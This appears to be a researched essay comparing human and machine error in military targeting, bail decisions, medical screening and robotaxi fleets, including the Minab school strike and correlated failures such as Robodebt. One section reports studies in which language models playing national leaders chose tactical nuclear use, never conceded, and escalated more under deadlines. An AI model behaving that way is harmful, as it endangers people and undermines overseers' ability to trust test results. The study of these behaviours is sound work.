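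The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's testimony. One sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen must have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed his reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain, who was occupied with the gunboats, had less than a minute to decide.

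By then the crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military identification signal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from a plane on the ground, but he attributed it to the airliner. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but the Pentagon's investigation traces the identification to this operator. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff added that Aegis had never been able to identify aircraft types.

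The data were accurate, but the displays made them hard to use. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Smaller screens showed it as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued fiercely for such an indicator in the 1970s. One of his supervisor's objections was that the Navy had not asked for it.

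Ding also describes a possible explanation for the crew's reports. The computer may have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, then given 4474 to an American plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the descending American plane instead of the airliner. This remains a reconstruction, and investigators at the time favoured stress and "scenario fulfilment", which Arkin also blamed.

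It isn't certain that the altitude report mattered. In endorsements attached to the same investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely that the report settled the captain's decision, while the head of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Calling the disaster human error, like attributing 94% of car crashes to drivers, leaves out the design decisions that made the last mistake likely.

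### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have given death tolls of 168 and higher. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. Satellite pictures from 2018 show a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls.

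A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, so this was not an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. As far as anyone knows, the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit. The dispute is over how a school got on the target list, and almost everything known about that comes from anonymous officials.

In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. They thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible and described the error as a common human one. In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that the military's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to check old data, and that officials had ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings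 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The fullest account came in September, from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders select and coordinate targets. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Palantir denied on the record that it was responsible for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

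The July and September accounts don't fit together well, because if the software gave warnings, it is odd that staff had to assume it would. The warnings may have appeared in another program or reached other people, but outsiders can't tell without the investigation's report. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late September. UN investigators concluded in September that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

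Some critics argue that faster targeting removed the chances to catch the mistake. Two separate effects are involved:

wrong strikes = *N* × *q* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of proposed targets, *q* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong. If staff prepare 100 and catch 90% of the wrong ones, they can expect 0.1 wrong strikes. If they prepare 1,000 and catch only half, they can expect five. Speed has then multiplied the number of wrong strikes by 50, although the proportion has risen only fivefold.

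The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school. A review was not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have caught the error.

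There is good reason to doubt that AI was essential to the mistake. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used old maps and military planners assumed that someone had checked the target. The Minab data had also been wrong for about a decade, so planners could have made the same error without faster software. Because the school was a fixed target, there was plenty of time to check it before the war. The administration gave the order to hit so many targets at once.

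AI may still have made people more confident in old data. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) suggests that if Maven took in the wrong label unchecked, the system did not create the error but may have "laundered it" into the strike plan. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that such systems can flag old data and request newer images, so feeding one outdated data would be a preventable failure to set it up properly.

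The strongest evidence that software could have helped comes from a person familiar with the matter, who told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had since added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these had already found some anomalies. This source is also anonymous, but the claim is plausible, because a program can check the date on every entry in a database and a hurried planner can't. Crootof blames the Pentagon's process more than its technology, and cites research that attributed half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification, long before Maven became central to targeting.

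### How well software recognises targets

The failure at Minab was in the records, but targeting software can also misidentify objects in current images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, so Maven made about two and a half times as many mistakes. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

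These figures are dated, since image recognition has improved, but news reports on Minab in 2026 were still quoting them, and no newer comparison seems to be public. They also don't show which kind of error the software makes, which is what a commander most needs to know. Software that overlooks 40 tanks in 100 and software that mistakes 40 tractors for tanks could both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first error wastes opportunities to strike, while the second could kill 40 farmers.

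According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force system from 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90% confidence. An operator who relied on that confidence rating would have expected ten errors in every 100 identifications, rather than about 75. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, blamed the errors on unsuitable training data.

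Drones in Ukraine regularly use a more limited kind of autonomy. An operator chooses a target on a screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

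That is evidence about steering, not about whether the operator chose the right target. Suppose operators send 100 drones and five of the chosen targets are civilian. On average, fewer than one civilian target is hit if 15% of the drones arrive, and nearly four are hit if 75% arrive. The share of hits that are wrong stays at 5%, because better steering makes each drone more likely to arrive but doesn't change the choice of target.

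Much less is known about drones that find their own targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He and every other Ukrainian drone maker the outlet interviewed leave the final decision to a person. But another Ukrainian company, Saker, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator's approval. No independent count of those attacks or their errors is public.

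Matviyuk wants to give people a smaller role, and thinks automatic targeting would work well in large offensives against unconcealed targets. That may be true of detecting targets, but finding tanks in the open is easier than telling whether the people beside them are surrendering, and there is little public evidence from Ukraine on how well automated systems can recognize surrender.

### Language models in simulated crises

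Recognising a target is a different skill from judging whether to attack at all. Researchers have begun to test this judgement in large language models by having them play political and military leaders in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. There were 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. On every turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the games, but full-scale attacks on cities were rare. No model ever chose an option that involved making concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

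Payne's striking result doesn't show that the models are more reckless than people, because no people played the same games. Scenarios with high stakes and a winner may lead any player to escalate, and a model may escalate more readily if it identifies the scenario as a game than it would in a real crisis. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. That makes Payne's result more worrying, but Pauly's players faced different scenarios and rules.

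*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with those of teams simulated by language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, depending on the details of the scenario. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its simulated players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices.

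That last finding matters to anyone using a model to predict an enemy's behaviour, since real leaders differ. Both studies used outdated models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the deadline effect in Payne's games suggests that a model could behave well in most tests and badly in a real crisis. Only the 2024 study compared models directly with people, though its experts were choosing moves in a game.

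### Anthropic's refusal

In a dispute shortly before the war with Iran, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the model too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and responded by labelling the company's product a "supply chain risk". Crootof calls this a transparent attempt to punish Anthropic, and argues that the company's warning about reliability is credible because military contractors normally have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

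That is a fair argument, though Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and it refused without publishing an error rate that others could check. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out. But that objection is about who should decide, and is not evidence that the model is reliable enough.

For weapons, the refusal covered only those that act without a person. Claude was already part of Maven. Air Force Times says Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times reports that it identified points of interest but did not directly create targets. A person still had to approve each strike, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have kept the school in Minab off the target list.

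## How algorithms and people compare in decisions about individuals

Unlike armies, courts and hospitals can often find out what happened to the people they made decisions about. Psychologists have used records of these outcomes since the mid-twentieth century to compare experts with formulas.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of predicting what will happen to someone. In *clinical prediction*, an expert studies the evidence and forms a judgement. In *statistical prediction*, someone puts the evidence into a fixed formula, which may be as simple as a table of how often past parolees with similar records went back to prison. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would break parole or succeed in training. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative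 Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experienced experts fared no better against the formulas than beginners did. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

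Consistency alone explains much of the gap. Suppose an expert follows a sensible rule but applies it unevenly, so that some of the variation in her judgements is random. If accuracy is the correlation between judgement and outcome, then

expert's accuracy = accuracy of her own rule × √*c*

where *c* is the share of the variation in her judgements that comes from the rule. If *c* is a half and the rule has an accuracy of 0.50, hers is only 0.35. A formula that merely copies her rule will therefore beat her. Lewis Goldberg found this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Formulas that imitated the clinicians were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with random weights could outperform experts, as long as each factor counted in the right direction.

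Meehl also described the best case for ignoring a formula. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a formula will predict that he'll go this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. The research on bail is largely about whether judges have this kind of information and use it well.

### The defendants nobody released

An American judge who releases a defendant before trial may learn that it was a mistake, because the defendant misses a court date or the police arrest him again, but the judge never learns whether jailing a defendant was needless, since nobody can see what that person would have done outside. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A judge may have jailed some defendants because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo in an example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. Assuming that these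 defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record would then make them look too safe, and make a program that recommended releasing them look too good.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this problem, using arrests in New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Suppose lenient and strict judges each get 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judges release 850 people, of whom 150 miss court, and the strict judges release 750, of whom 120 miss court. A program then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judges' 850 to jail instead. If 60 of those 100 had missed court, only 90 of the program's 750 releases would have missed court, compared with 120 of the strict judges' 750. Everyone counted was actually released, so their behavior is known.

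The method can't show how defendants jailed by even the lenient judges would have behaved if released, so the researchers tried various assumptions about them. They estimated that a program could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Sunstein's lecture relied on this study.

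The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A program that learned to imitate the judges did better than they did, just as Goldberg's formulas had done better than the clinicians.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and reached a narrower but safer conclusion than Kleinberg's, using weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a program decide the cases where they made those mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs jail against crime.

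### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared people's predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use. They recruited participants online and showed them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of 20 of them was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

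Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in 2020 and got almost the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was correct, which is faster feedback than any judge gets. When Lin and colleagues removed that feedback, people did considerably worse. Algorithms also beat people on three other datasets and when the descriptions included more facts.

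The claim that COMPAS is no better than strangers on the internet therefore holds only when conditions favour the strangers. Dressel and Farid's other finding, that COMPAS added almost nothing to two simple facts, has held up better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial scores with an *AUC* of between 0.64 and 0.73. Given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, such a score ranks the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

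### What happened when judges received scores

The gains Kleinberg reported came from a simulation in which a program replaced the judges. In practice, courts give judges a score and let them ignore it. The most thoroughly tested of these scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates a defendant's risk from age and eight facts about criminal history, and comes with a recommendation.

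From 2017 to 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin provided the PSA at a randomly chosen half of first court hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed new offences, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

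A randomised trial also avoids much of the selective labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and judges release 700 of each. With the score, 560 of those released stay out of trouble, and without it 550 do. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judges with the score released ten more of these people, so they imposed about ten fewer needless bails, even though nobody knows the total number of needless bails.

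Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases. The PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They estimated that relying on the PSA alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed. The language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judge. The PSA was not clearly preferable to the judge whether they treated a needless bail as a hundredth as bad as a release that leads to a new crime, a hundred times as bad, or anything in between.

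Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why the PSA made no difference to outcomes. It was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones, and bail itself seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently depending on the court's decision. If so, even a perfect forecast could hardly have reduced crime.

Risk scores have a flaw that better prediction wouldn't fix. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, observe that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest, and bail would reduce the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second's unchanged. They have the same score, but the judge has a reason to set bail only for the first. Bail can even increase the risk, and Imai and colleagues have a category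 for defendants who would reoffend only if the judge imposed it.

Their data come from a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas in Dane County the recommendations had been harsher than the judges. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that the Utah judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. The two-year rearrest rate was 16.3% without a score and 17.1% with one. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about two percentage points. This is still the most encouraging of the field results for anyone who regards cash bail as a harm in itself.

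Other studies found small or short-lived effects. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that pretrial detention in a large Texas county fell by 8.5% when risk scores were introduced, but that the effect lasted no more than two months. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that using risk scores in sentencing did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, partly because judges systematically departed from the recommendations.

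*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges in an American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. On average, the defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Less skilled judges also became stricter with everyone after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release.

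The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have used facts that the algorithm ignored, such as drug problems, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The PSA did worse than a judge in Wisconsin, but a different score did better than most judges in Angelova's city, so the field studies don't show that either judges or algorithms are generally better. A court that buys a score and gives it to its judges has little reason to expect gains close to Kleinberg's.

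### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine now has a much larger trial with a clearer outcome. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to one in which a commercial AI program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore tested whether AI could replace most second readings, not whether it could replace radiologists altogether.

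The final results came out in January 2026. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was only about 11 cancers (82 against 93), which could easily be due to chance. The trial's conclusion, which is weaker than AusDoc's headline, was that AI was *non-inferior*, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

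AI made a much bigger difference to how many cancers the radiologists found at screening, which rose by 29%, from 262 to 338. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose too:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This gives 338 ÷ 420, or 80.5%, with AI and 262 ÷ 355, or 73.8%, without. epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups, so the improvement did not come from calling back more healthy women.

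Higher sensitivity is only partly good news, however. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Of the remaining extra cancers, some would probably have been found at a later screening, and treating them earlier may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those only does harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, which is reassuring, though both differences are based on a small number of cases.

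AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A screening service with too few radiologists would have good reason to adopt the system even if it found no additional cancers.

### Written cases and real patients

Language models have done very well on written medical cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors a set of difficult cases in 2024. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual reference materials. But whoever writes such a case has already asked the patient the right questions and left out most of the irrelevant details.

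Researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital ran a more realistic test by giving a later OpenAI model the actual, untidy records of emergency patients. Using only what staff had recorded on arrival, the model gave the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in about half. However, the model relied on notes a nurse had taken, and nobody treated a patient on its advice.

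A language model that can identify a condition from a written case may still fail to help a patient who consults it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test on written cases alone would not show whether they do.

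The largest study in ordinary clinics comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health and OpenAI followed nearly 40,000 visits in 2025. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the model. In the model group, 3.8% of patients later told the clinics they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change average outcomes. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Because the study compared clinicians with and without a model, it provides little evidence of how a model would perform in a clinician's place.

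### Systems that decide alone

A few medical systems already work without a doctor's approval. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient needs a specialist. In its main trial it detected the disease in 87% of patients who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

An eye specialist might detect a higher share of cases than the program, but only among patients who attend the appointment. In a trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the automated test at a routine appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to a specialist went. If the program detects cases in young people at the same rate as before, it would find 87% of those in the first group. A specialist who made no mistakes would find about 22% of those in the second, assuming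 that the patients who went were no more likely to have the disease than those who didn't. Comparing diagnoses of the same photographs would not account for this difference in attendance.

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI. The program covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers and other drugs with a high risk of abuse. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can issue renewals without a doctor's review.

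Doctronic's evidence was that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). But agreeing with a doctor doesn't prove the AI was right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. The review of 250 renewals is more relevant. If it found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. It is also impossible to say whether a 1% error rate would be an improvement without knowing how many people are currently harmed because they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

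### What "better" leaves out

A decision system can be more accurate than people overall and still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied, also correctly, that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of reoffending whether they were Black or white.

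| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| The score flags as high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged but won't reoffend | 20 | 12 |

In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags will reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend (40%) and 12 of the 70 in group B (17%). As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, when groups reoffend at different rates, no model can make both the reliability of its flags and its error rates equal across the groups, except in very unusual circumstances. The same limit applies to human judges, though they rarely leave records that would let anyone calculate their error rates. Someone has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and people who will go to jail because of a wrong flag have good reason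 to care more about equal error rates.

The table also assumes that we know who reoffended, when courts know only whom the police arrested. If officers patrol one district twice as heavily, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a score that predicts arrests perfectly would then overstate how dangerous they are. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar fault in American healthcare in 2019. A widely used program selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 18% to 47%.

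Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, but some defendants miss them because they flee and others because they forget. In New York, text message reminders reduced missed dates by about a fifth, which suggests that a reminder would have been better than jail or bail for many "high-risk" defendants.

Comparisons of accuracy also usually cover only the first decision and leave out appeals. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of applicants for a benefit, but appeals correct half of those errors. A program wrongly refuses only 8%, but its reasons are so hard to discover that appeals correct hardly any errors. After appeals, the program leaves nearly 8% of applicants without money they are owed, compared with 5% for the officials, even though its first decisions were more accurate.

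A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the facts used to calculate the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required that courts receive written warnings about the score's limits.

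People don't always get a hearing when a human makes the decision, either. In the Utah trial, judges made the first decision about bail from a paper file, usually with only the arresting officer's account. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything at that stage. Article 22 of the GDPR gives some people more opportunity to be heard than this, even when software makes the decision.

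## How machine errors arise and spread across many systems

One fault can make many machines fail together, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. Comparisons of accuracy, whether for bail scores or robotaxis, usually treat each error as a separate event, however.

### One average, different risks

Take *N* units, each of which fails on a given day with probability *p*. The failures of any two units have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that the two always fail together. The average number of failures is *Np* whatever *r* is. The variance, which measures how widely the daily count scatters around that average, is

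variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

For 1,000 cars with *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation between cars | Average failures a day | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 999 | 31.6 |

In the first row, ten or more cars would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. In the last row, no cars fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail together on the remaining day.

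The middle row shows how much a small correlation matters in a large fleet. A correlation of 0.01 could mean that one in 100 of each car's failures comes from a fault that stops the whole fleet. At these rates, such a fault would occur about once in 270 years, so the company might never see it. But the correlation would also be 0.01 if the cars always failed in groups of 11, about once every 11 days. The two fleets have the same variance but very different worst days, so analysts need to know the group size as well as the correlation.

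Failures that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same number spread out. A city's hospitals can treat one badly injured person a day for three years, but not 1,000 in one evening. A thousand cars that stall at once can block every route to a fire, while one blocks only a lane. A government may accept an apology for one mistaken drone attack, but 50 in an hour could start a war.

Clustering makes little difference when harms just add up. A thousand scratched bumpers cost about the same to repair whether the scratches happen in one day or over three years. Clustering can even help investigators, who are likely to notice 1,000 failures in a day but may take years to notice that failures occurring once a day have a common cause.

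### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data that city officials obtained, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice, a local news site, that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

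The cars were still in working order. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and cars waited in the road for answers. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the company's whole fleet. The mobile network also failed, which cut some cars off from the assistants.

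A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If 70 assistants can answer 70 requests a minute and 100 arrive, 900 are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask will wait about 13 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this delay, because the car would have had an answer almost at once. The requests for help that made each car safer on an ordinary day made the fleet more dangerous in a power cut. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one.

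About 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. A commentary on the Chinese site iFeng says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their emergency rule to stop where they were. That rule is sensible when a single car has a problem on a quiet street, but in Wuhan it left cars standing on ring roads, and some passengers waited nearly two hours for help. Police reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, though iFeng mentions several rear-end collisions.

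S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars after the incident. Authorisations were in force again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). The final draft of a compulsory Chinese safety standard requires cars to cope on their own when the connection fails.

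Waymo has since become more cautious about emergencies it can predict. It had already reduced its fleet when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, and it then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists only two cars that blocked traffic or broke down. Earthquakes come without such warning, and Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after the power cut, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle one.

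### One rule and 433,000 people

Simple software can have shared faults too. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took the person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

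A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim a benefit. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on the benefit. The average is right for anyone with a steady wage, so tests on such people would have found no errors. But the scheme mostly dealt with people who moved in and out of work.

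Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Officials had sometimes averaged people's incomes before, but they had also checked with employers. Under Robodebt, the government dropped most of that checking and left people to disprove their debts. It also went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

From 2017, tribunal members ruled in favour of some people who appealed, finding that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so each ruling settled only one person's case, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Officials had also received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was doubtful without a change in the law. Most of the blame belongs to the people who chose the rule and kept using it after these warnings, but they could not have applied it to so many cases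 so quickly without automation.

### Many firms, one algorithm

Unconnected organisations can share a fault if they buy the same product. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program, the chance is one in ten.

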